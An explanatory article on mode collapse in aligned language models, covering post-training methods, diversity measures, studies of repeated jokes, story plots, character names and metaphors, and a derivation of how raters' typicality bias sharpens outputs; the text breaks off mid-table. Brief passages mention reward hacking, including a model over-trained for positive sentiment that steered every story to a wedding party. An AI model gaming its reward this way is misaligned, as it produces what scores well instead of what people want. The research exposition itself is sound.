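# Mode collapse in creative writing and social simulation: why aligned language models give one answer where many are equally good

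## What is mode collapse in a language model, and how is it measured?

Mode collapse is the concentration of a language model's probability on one or a few answers when many others would be acceptable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the request "Tell me a joke about coffee", which gets the same reply all five times it is made: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" No model is named, so this is an illustration and not a measurement. The joke is fine, but so are many other coffee jokes, such as "What do you call sad coffee? Depresso", and few readers would call either of these two clearly better.

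Repetition doesn't matter to someone who wants one joke, but it is a problem for a writer who asks for thirty story openings to choose from. It is worse in social simulation, where a researcher uses a model to stand in for survey respondents or conversation partners, because a hundred simulated people who all give the most likely answer don't reflect the variety of a real population. Researchers mostly agree that this narrowing comes from post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, but they disagree about why. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a slight human preference for typical text, which determines the choice between equally good answers. Others attribute it to the training algorithms or the example answers from which the model learns.

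### From a prompt to a distribution

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the text ends. The finished text is called a completion, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over completions, and each request draws one sample from it. The mode of the distribution is the most likely completion. People also use "mode" more loosely for a cluster of completions that mean much the same thing, and most discussion of mode collapse concerns these clusters.

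Many interfaces let the user set a temperature, *T*. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1, it samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at *T* = 0 the program always takes the most likely one. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal.

Concentrated output is often desirable. A model that answers "Paris" every time it is asked for the capital of France has not collapsed, because no other answer is correct.

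### The stages of post-training

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, and its distribution roughly matches what people have written, both good and bad. Developers turn it into an aligned model in up to three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to give those answers a higher probability.

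Next comes preference training. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgements. It assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, with even odds when the scores are equal. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

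$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's distribution lies from that of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. The penalty limits how far the model moves because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model can learn to score highly with text that nobody wants. The larger the weight β, the closer the model stays to its starting point. Theoretical treatments often take the base model as the starting point, but in practice it is usually the model produced by SFT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of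 the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

The most recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each completion, for instance by comparing a math answer with the known solution, and the model receives a reward if the completion passes.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how the "Think" version of Olmo 3, a family of open models, was trained. The developers used SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty. They released a copy of the model after every stage, so outsiders can look for the point where its outputs lose variety.

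### How the term came to language models

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones, and such generators often end up repeating a few successful images. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) applied the term to language models. janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, to the effect that there is no one answer, and it often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean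 towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

Raising the sampling temperature did not cure the collapse. It should have if, as several people suggested to janus, the collapse was equivalent to sampling at a low temperature. At 1.4, the replies to the question about bugs barely changed. At 1.9, they stayed close to the stock reply at first but soon became incoherent.

A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, one sensible alternative has 1%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens have a billionth each. At a temperature of 1.4, the most likely token is still drawn about 95% of the time and the alternative under 4%. At 1.9, the most likely token is drawn about half the time and the sensible alternative still only about 4%, while the nonsensical tokens together account for 46%.

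janus also found that the stock replies were hard to dislodge from within. When janus changed words in the middle of a reply and let the model carry on, the text often came back to the same conclusion, once word for word.

The best-known early example of mode collapse attributed to RLHF came from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead. The post describing it was first titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but later the same month janus reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that text-davinci-002 had never had RLHF. A reply to the update relayed OpenAI's description of the method, which was fine-tuning on answers that people had written and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also says that davinci-002 was trained with SFT and that only its successor, davinci-003, was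 trained with true RLHF.

RLHF may still have played a part. Another reply quotes Jan Leike of OpenAI, who had explained that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF and had collapsed, the new model may have picked up the collapse from their outputs during supervised training, but the public record does not settle whether this happened.

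In March 2023 a follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, and the peak at 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the most spread-out probabilities. The follow-up acknowledges that a handful of prompts proves little, and notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did show narrower probabilities after RLHF. The phenomenon and its name survived, but these results are a good reason not to treat "mode collapse" and "RLHF" as the same thing.

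The term's meaning has shifted slightly since janus used it for drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns. *PRISM* (2026) emphasises meaning, defining mode collapse as concentration on "a small set of familiar semantic modes". *Generative AI mode collapse* extends the term to image generators and their recognisable house styles.

The similar term "model collapse" refers to the decay that sets in when developers train a model on text that models wrote, then train another on that model's output, and so on. Shumailov and colleagues, whose result Karouzos and colleagues cite, found that the rare cases at the edges of the distribution progressively disappear. Mode collapse differs in that it can happen within the post-training of a single model, even when humans wrote all the training data.

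### What to count

The Conjecture follow-up measured collapse by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it concentrates it on one. A commenter objected that this measure could miss collapse entirely, and cited an anecdote from janus's post. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus that a team there had accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model steered every story it was given to a wedding party. Token by token, such stories may be as unpredictable as any others, even though they all end up in the same place.

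*Per-prompt diversity* is how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ from one another, while *diversity across prompts* is how much answers to different prompts differ. A model with one fixed joke for each of a hundred topics has no per-prompt diversity, but a reader who saw only one joke per topic wouldn't notice. This is roughly what janus saw in text-davinci-002, which gave different stock replies to different prompts. The wedding-party model had little diversity across prompts, because even unrelated prompts led to wedding parties. Karouzos and colleagues report that Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduces both kinds of diversity. The coffee joke is a failure of per-prompt diversity, which is also what most research on tied completions (different completions of one prompt that are equally good at the task) measures.

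Two responses can also mean the same thing in different words. "What made an espresso call 911? Being mugged" is the same joke as the one about the police report, though the two share only the word "mugged".

The usual measure of wording is **distinct-n**, the number of different *n*-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of *n*-word sequences. The police-report joke has twelve words, all different, so five copies contain 12 distinct words out of 60, and distinct-1 is 0.20. Replacing one copy with the "Depresso" joke gives 18 distinct words out of 55, or 0.33. Long texts score lower whatever their content, because they repeat common words. Karouzos and colleagues correct for this with a variant that divides the number of distinct sequences by the number expected from random draws.

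Researchers compare the meanings of answers using embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their similarity score, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues count any negative score as 0, take the **mean pairwise similarity** over all pairs of answers to a prompt, and subtract it from 1. They call the result semantic diversity and give it as a percentage.

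The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. On a set of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the stories became more varied in wording but more similar in content: the corrected wording score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the rise in the wording score may be due to the sampling temperature. Base models tend to get stuck repeating themselves at low temperatures, and the researchers sampled every model at 0.6, though the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. Temperature is a less likely explanation for the fall in embedding distance, since a lower setting would if anything make the base model's stories more alike.

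The **Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng devised, turns the same similarities into a number of answers. Put the similarities between all *n* answers into an *n*-by-*n* table, divide every entry by *n*, and compute the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$. These add up to 1, and each substantial one corresponds, loosely, to a separate group of answers. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

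It equals 1 when all the answers are identical and *n* when all are unrelated.

Suppose a sample has five jokes, four identical and the fifth unrelated to them. Of the ten possible pairs, six join two copies of the repeated joke and have a similarity of 1, while the four that include the unrelated joke have a similarity of 0. The mean similarity is 6/10 = 0.6, so the semantic diversity is 40%. For the Vendi score, the table has a block of ones for the four copies and a single one for the remaining joke. Dividing the table by five gives nonzero eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2. The sum in the formula is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50, and the exponential of 0.50 is 1.65. The score is below 2, the number of distinct jokes, because one of them appears only once in the five.

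| Five jokes | Mean pairwise similarity | Semantic diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1.0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Four identical, one unrelated | 0.6 | 40% | 1.65 |
| Three of one, two of another | 0.4 | 60% | 1.96 |
| All unrelated | 0.0 | 100% | 5.00 |

In practice, an embedding model will not give two coffee jokes a similarity of zero, because both are about coffee. If the odd joke had a similarity of 0.5 to the others, the semantic diversity would drop to 20% and the Vendi score to 1.50, even though the jokes had not changed. The numbers therefore depend on the embedding model. Zhang and colleagues use a different one from Karouzos and colleagues, so a percentage from one paper should not be compared with a score from the other, though comparisons within a paper are safer.

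The two scores also differ in that semantic diversity levels off as variety increases, while the Vendi score keeps rising. If a large sample repeats ten unrelated jokes equally often, its semantic diversity is about 90% and its Vendi score is 10. With a hundred such jokes, semantic diversity would rise only to 99%, but the Vendi score would rise to 100. Neither score measures quality, so a model that produced gibberish could score well on both.

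When a question has a known list of right answers, a simpler measure works without embeddings. **Coverage** is the share of valid answers that appear at least once in a given number of samples. Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 valid answers, and collected 100 replies to each. When they asked for one answer at a time, nearly all the replies were correct, but they covered on average a tenth of the valid answers.

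Coverage doesn't measure proportions. A model that named California 51 times and each of the other 49 states once would have full coverage. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compute the KL divergence between how often a model gives each answer and how often that answer appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. This comparison is reasonable for state names. But simulated people's answers have to be compared with actual people's answers, whose frequencies may be quite different from those in text.

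## How alike are the jokes, poems and stories that models write?

Researchers have used several methods to measure how repetitive models' writing is, from counting repeated jokes to comparing whole plots. Aligned models are repetitive by each measure, but how repetitive depends on what the researchers count and whom they compare the models with.

### Jokes

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT between January and March of that year. They used ten wordings, such as "Can you tell me a joke, please?", and opened a new conversation for every request so that earlier jokes could not influence later ones. After they merged jokes that differed only in their introduction, layout or minor wording, 25 jokes accounted for 917 of the 1,008, and the top four made up half.

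| Joke | Times told | Share of all jokes |
|---|---|---|
| The scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field | 140 | 13.9% |
| The tomato that turned red because it saw the salad dressing | 122 | 12.1% |
| The math book that was sad because it had too many problems | 121 | 12.0% |
| The atoms that scientists don't trust because they make up everything | 119 | 11.8% |
| The cookie that went to the doctor because it felt crumbly | 79 | 7.8% |

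This repertoire is small, but the repetition is less extreme than in the coffee example, where the same joke came back five times out of five. By these counts, two jokes drawn at random would match a little over 7% of the time, about as often as if ChatGPT had picked evenly from 13 jokes. Five identical jokes in a row would turn up about once in 8,000 sets of five. But these requests were broader, and a model has fewer stock jokes to draw on when the joke has to be about coffee.

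All 25 jokes already existed, and an ordinary internet search finds them word for word. Jentzsch and Kersting had suspected that ChatGPT might be using a fixed list, but the uneven counts made this less likely, and so did some of the failures. ChatGPT told one joke about a man who put his money in the freezer because he wanted cold hard cash, and another about a man who put his watch in the blender to make time fly. Twice it had the man put his money in the blender to make time fly, which makes no sense as a joke and is unlikely to have come from a fixed list.

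The atoms joke was still appearing in model output three years later. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten jokes from a model trained with standard SFT. Three are the atoms joke, and four are about a chicken that went to a séance to get to the other side. The paper uses the list to promote an alternative training method, so it is a selected example and weak evidence of how often models repeat jokes this much.

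Neither source has a human comparison. People also retell jokes they have heard, and many of a thousand strangers asked for one might tell a joke about a scarecrow.

### Plots

Stories written by models often repeat plots rather than wording. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) shows this with *Give It Up*, a very short story by Franz Kafka. A man hurrying to the station in an unfamiliar town asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and abruptly turns away. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the story up to this ending and collected 100 new endings at a temperature of 1. None resembled Kafka's. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and there is a bakery on the way in 16. A reader who saw only one of these endings would find it competent.

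To measure such echoes on a larger scale, Xu and colleagues cut stories into short segments and tested how readily a model would come up with each segment's events by itself. For segment *i*, they stop the story at some earlier segment *j* and have the model write a number of fresh continuations from there. GPT-4 then judges whether each continuation contains a similar event, ignoring details such as names and dates. The share that do is $p_{i,j}$. The uniqueness score of the segment, which they call Sui Generis, is a weighted average over all the earlier stopping points:

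$$\mathrm{SG}_i=\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}},\qquad \lambda<1$$

With natural logarithms, an event that appears in half the continuations adds 0.7 before weighting, and one that appears in 1 of 100 adds 4.6. Early stopping points weigh more because λ is below 1. One of the paper's examples is a story about a police investigator in 1989 who finds a 2016 Toyota wrapped around a lamp post. The discovery of an unconscious driver in the car recurs even when the model is given only the opening. A visit to a scientist's laboratory recurs in continuations that start much later, after the story has mentioned the scientist. The driver is therefore the greater cliché and gets the lower score.

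They applied the score to 100 stories, about 3,700 segments, using GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. The human material came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories from one another's prompts, and from Wikipedia's plot summaries of television episodes. The models' stories often combined the same odd plot elements, which recurred both within one model's output and across the two models. Human plots rarely recurred, even in part. The scores correlated moderately with how surprising human readers found each segment.

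*Echoes in AI* compares every story, whether a person or a model wrote it, with alternatives that a model wrote. A human story therefore scores well if it differs from what models write, even if a hundred people would have written the same thing. The paper shows that models repeat themselves and each other and seldom produce a plot that a person wrote. It can't show that people repeat one another less, because it never compares one person's story with another's for the same prompt.

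Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, make that comparison. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts and two human stories for each prompt. Every story was 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The two stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models then each wrote two stories per prompt. Four were large commercial-grade systems (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were open models of around 30 billion parameters (Gemma 3, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3), and three were versions of the smaller OLMo 3 7B, saved at different stages of its post-training.

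A judge reads a reference story and two candidates, all written from the same prompt, and decides which candidate's narrative is more similar to the reference's. People judged 100 such triplets, with two annotators for each, and agreed with each other 86% of the time. When the reference came from a model and the candidates from a person and a different model, they chose the model's story in 91% of judgements. Even when the reference was a human story, they chose the model's candidate over the other person's in 73% of judgements, though that figure comes from only 11 triplets.

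For the full set of 53,240 triplets, the researchers had GPT-5 break each story down into its themes, actions and outcomes, and compared the embeddings of those. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, it was rated closer to the reference 80% to 90% of the time for nearly all the larger models, and 74% of the time for Kimi K2.5. When people wrote both the reference and one candidate, the human candidate was rated closer only 31% of the time.

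The two results can't be compared directly, because the human candidate was always paired with a model's story, while the model's candidate was mostly paired with stories from the other nine models. The 31% is striking because it falls below the 50% expected if human and model stories were interchangeable, which means a person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's.

This result fits a simple picture in which human stories scatter widely around a typical plot and model stories bunch up near the middle. A human story out on one side is then closer to the middle than to most other human stories, which lie in all directions. Thennal D K and Hatzel draw much the same conclusion, that the leading models settle on an average narrative. In a second analysis that supports this, GPT-5 judged the triplets directly. Among the verdicts it marked as fully confident, the human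 candidate won 7% of the time against the large commercial-grade models, 22% against the mid-sized open ones and 50% against the OLMo 7B versions. The OLMo 7B models' stories were no closer to a given human story than another person's was, while the stronger models had moved closer to human writing without becoming as varied.

The upvote filter may overstate how varied human stories are. Readers on a story-prompt forum probably reward unexpected takes, so stories that pass 100 upvotes could differ from each other more than stories by two random amateurs would.

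### Names

Repeated character names are easier to count than repeated plots, because two names either match or they don't. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models, about 200 stories per model in each condition. Each story had to include five things, which the model received as pictures or as a list of words. The paper mainly tests remedies, but its baseline, where models chose names freely, measures how much names repeat.

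The measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories have the same name. If $c_i$ characters have name *i*, out of *N* named characters altogether, that chance is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The chance of a match averaged 7.3% across 19 of the models. (The remaining one, Llama 3.3 70B, gave proper names in only 12% of its stories, too few to average.) This is close to the figure for ChatGPT's jokes, and equivalent to picking every character's name at random from a list of about 14. The most common name accounted for more than a fifth of a typical model's characters. Models differed a lot, with a 3.8% chance of a match for GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Versions of the same models that reason before answering did no better.

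Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages. The languages shared few other names, and their lists of the 50 most frequent names overlapped by less than a tenth on average. Some names were common in only one model's stories. Tiber, for example, was the most frequent name in Gemma 3's English stories and appeared in its German ones as Tiberius.

Names also seem to be an extreme case. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also compared the first four words of the stories. For the median model, the most common opening began only 3% to 4% of stories, although for one model it began 22%. So even when a model calls every heroine Elara, the rest of the text may be less uniform.

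The paper compares the names with birth registries, not with human fiction. Leo is the top name in both the French stories and the French registry, but 16.6% of the characters have it, compared with 0.7% of newborns. In English, none of the five most common names in the models' stories is in the registry's top 100. The models therefore don't choose names at the rates parents do, but novelists don't either. A fair comparison would need the names in a large collection of human short stories.

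### Different models, similar answers

A writer tired of one model's habits might switch to another, but this helps less if both models have collapsed onto similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They ran more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, with top-p set to 0.9, which slightly reduces variety by excluding the least likely tokens, up to a tenth of the total probability.

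Answers from the same model had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers overlapped word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a product description of an iPhone case, and two Qwen models produced an identical nine-word motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

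A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they add that this only gives a sense of the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a better comparison in answers from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They selected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model, Claude Fable 5, label each answer's main idea.

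Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the effect is real, since answers exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as different ideas would, but much smaller than the original comparison suggested. The ratio is rough because it isn't entirely clear whether the 61% counts single pairs or averages per request. The correction weakens the results between models most, because an average similarity of 0.71 between two models is about what two unrelated ideas on the same topic would score.

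Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. All 50 could come from one model if every model wrote only in its own manner. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 of the 25 models if the models were indistinguishable. The models' answers therefore overlap, but each model also has some habits of its own, as the stories about Tiber suggest.

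The example that drew the most attention, and the closest of these to poetry, is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues gave it to all 25 models and plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map, with similar answers close together. Two regions stood out, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. But reducing embeddings to two dimensions discards much of the information in them. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, the two dimensions of such a map captured only 25% to 41% of the variation.

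Schaeffer and colleagues therefore sorted the metaphors by content. They collected 750 new answers from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Claude Fable 5 to label what each compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The weaver came fourth with 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85% used the river. The river was even more common in the older answers from the original 43 models, at 90%, while weaving appeared in 3%.

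So the two-cluster description is wrong, but the answers are hardly more varied than it suggests. If they were split evenly between two clusters, a second answer would differ from the first half the time. With 85% of answers on the river, two answers drawn at random would both be about rivers 72% of the time. The correction still matters, because the sculptors and pickpockets show that models can produce other metaphors. Most of those came from five models that tend to answer with a list, though, so not every model may be able to produce them. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried eleven other topics, including love, travel and the Internet, and on most measures of spread time was among the three least varied of the twelve.

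Newer models were still giving similar answers in early 2026. In the 15-model pool, which includes models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805 across the twelve topics. Jiang and colleagues had found similar levels in older models, although with different prompts. The figure may not apply to the successors of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that have since been released.

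Neither paper compares the models' answers with people's. People asked for a metaphor for time might well call it a river too, since that comparison goes back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but they threw the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people recruited online and to 22 models. For the statistical tests they kept only seven models, each from a different developer, so that related models such as the various Llamas would not inflate the similarity. The seven included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024.

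In one test, respondents list creative uses for a common object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. In another, they start from a given word and build a chain of up to 20 words, each the first that comes to mind after the one before. In the third, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Wenger and Kenett preferred these tests to stories because the answers are mostly lists. If models share a prose style, their stories will look alike even when the ideas differ, but a list of ten nouns leaves little room for style.

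Individually, the models' answers were at least as original as people's, but they were much more alike than people's were, even after the researchers controlled for differences in how people and models lay out their answers. Telling the models to be more creative increased the variety slightly, but people's answers were still more varied. As with the Kafka endings, any single answer looks fine, and the similarity is visible only when the answers are compared. This is stronger evidence of similarity between models than the embedding scores in *Artificial Hivemind*, because people took the same tests. Wenger and Kenett knew about the risk that had ruined the other pilot. They dropped 12 of their original 114 participants on suspicion of being bots, and as a second human group they used answers that earlier researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common.

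### Why a gap with people does not identify the cause

The two studies with the best human comparisons, one on narratives and one on creativity tests, both find that aligned models vary less than groups of people. Neither study can show whether alignment is the reason, because people differ from aligned models in many ways besides not having been through post-training.

A hundred people bring different backgrounds to the same prompt, unlike one model sampled repeatedly. They have read different books and had different mornings, and none of this is in the prompt. Thennal D K and Hatzel compare two stories by one model with stories by two people. Nobody knows how alike the stories would be if one person wrote both without remembering the first. A language model has learned from the writing of many people and could in principle reproduce their variety through random sampling alone. A human control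 group can't show whether any model does this, before or after alignment.

The text that models learn from may also be repetitive. The 25 jokes ChatGPT tells most often are common online. A base model that told jokes in the same proportions as they appear online would often repeat the popular ones, and this would not be mode collapse. The river metaphor could have the same explanation. Names like Elara are harder to explain this way because few parents choose them. Hamilton and Mimno have traced a related pattern in one open model, stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, to its post-training data.

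Different companies' models may also write alike because developers train on much the same web pages, and some train on text that other developers' models wrote. Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but list pretraining data, alignment, memorization and contamination among the possibilities.

Comparing an aligned model with its own base model, using the same prompts and sampling settings, would remove most of these differences, but this isn't easy to do with stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel tried to include the base version of OLMo 3 7B but left it out because it didn't write coherent stories and kept missing the word limit.

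## Why can a small bias pick one answer among many equally good ones?

Zhang and colleagues show algebraically how preference training could magnify raters' slight bias toward typical text. The bias matters little when one answer is clearly better than the rest, but when many are equally good, the aligned model gives the one that was already most likely under the base model.

### A reward with a bias in it

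Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

The first term, $r_{\text{true}}$, is the answer's true utility, or how well it does the task. The second is the typicality bias. It measures typicality by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the probability of the answer under the base model, because a base model gives high probability to text that resembles much of what people have written. The weight α is the strength of the bias. When α is positive, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful answers.

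The last term, $\epsilon(x)$, is noise that depends only on the prompt. It changes the reward of every answer to that prompt by the same amount, so it makes no difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that two rewards that differ only by such a term lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model.

Under the usual model of preference judgements, the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers one answer to another are *e* raised to the difference between their rewards. Suppose two jokes are equally good, but one is three times as likely as the other under the base model. The odds of preferring the more typical joke are then $3^{\alpha}$ to 1. With α = 0.1, that is 1.12 to 1, so the rater picks the typical joke 53% of the time. It would take more than a thousand such judgements to tell this rater from a coin toss with any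 confidence. (The values of α and β in this example and the ones below are illustrative.)

A more accurate reward model reproduces the raters' bias more faithfully. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more data doesn't remove the bias either, because it comes from the judgements themselves and not from sampling error.

### What training does with the bias

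Preference training looks for the model π that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For now, take the starting model to be the base model, as Zhang and colleagues do. This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so both parts of the objective are averages over the same answers. Combining them gives

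$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. Training can't change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the starting model, the reward and β. It can only change the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when this term is zero, which happens only when π equals $\pi^*$. The optimal model therefore takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales.

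The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

The next step is to insert the biased reward. The exponential of $(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the power α/β, and $\epsilon(x)$ disappears into the rescaling. This leaves

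$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The base model's probability for an answer affects the result twice, first because training starts from the base model and again because raters reward answers that the base model makes more likely. The sharpening exponent γ combines these two effects. It equals 1 when raters have no such bias and rises above 1 with any positive bias.

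A small bias can have a large effect because γ depends on the ratio of α to β. The rater who picks the typical joke 53% of the time has an α of 0.1, so γ is 2 when β is 0.1 and 11 when β is 0.01. The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a low β, which would make γ 101.

Rafailov and colleagues write that the KL penalty is partly meant to maintain variety and prevent mode collapse. A larger β brings γ closer to 1, but it also reduces the effect of utility, which is divided by β. A utility advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000 when β is 0.1, but by only 2.7 when β is 1. Raising β to reduce the bias therefore also removes most of what the model would have learned about quality.

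*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) arrives at the same algebra from a different problem, which is how to limit reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model's answers score well on an imperfect reward without being good. The paper's method deliberately adds a multiple of the starting model's log-probability to the reward, and the paper proves that this is equivalent to changing the starting model's temperature, applied to whole answers. The result also covers exponents below 1. At zero, the starting model's probabilities have no effect, so all equally good jokes would be equally likely. This would happen if raters preferred unfamiliar answers exactly enough to offset the penalty (α = −β). Below zero, unlikely answers are favored over equally good likely ones.

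### Five equally good jokes

When two completions are tied, their utility terms are equal and cancel. Only the base model's probabilities remain:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Five equally good coffee jokes might have base probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. For γ = 2, we square each probability to get 0.09, 0.0625, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01, then divide by their sum, 0.225. This raises the most likely joke's probability from 0.30 to 0.40. The table shows the results for larger exponents and the chance that five separate requests all get the same joke.

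| | Base model (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
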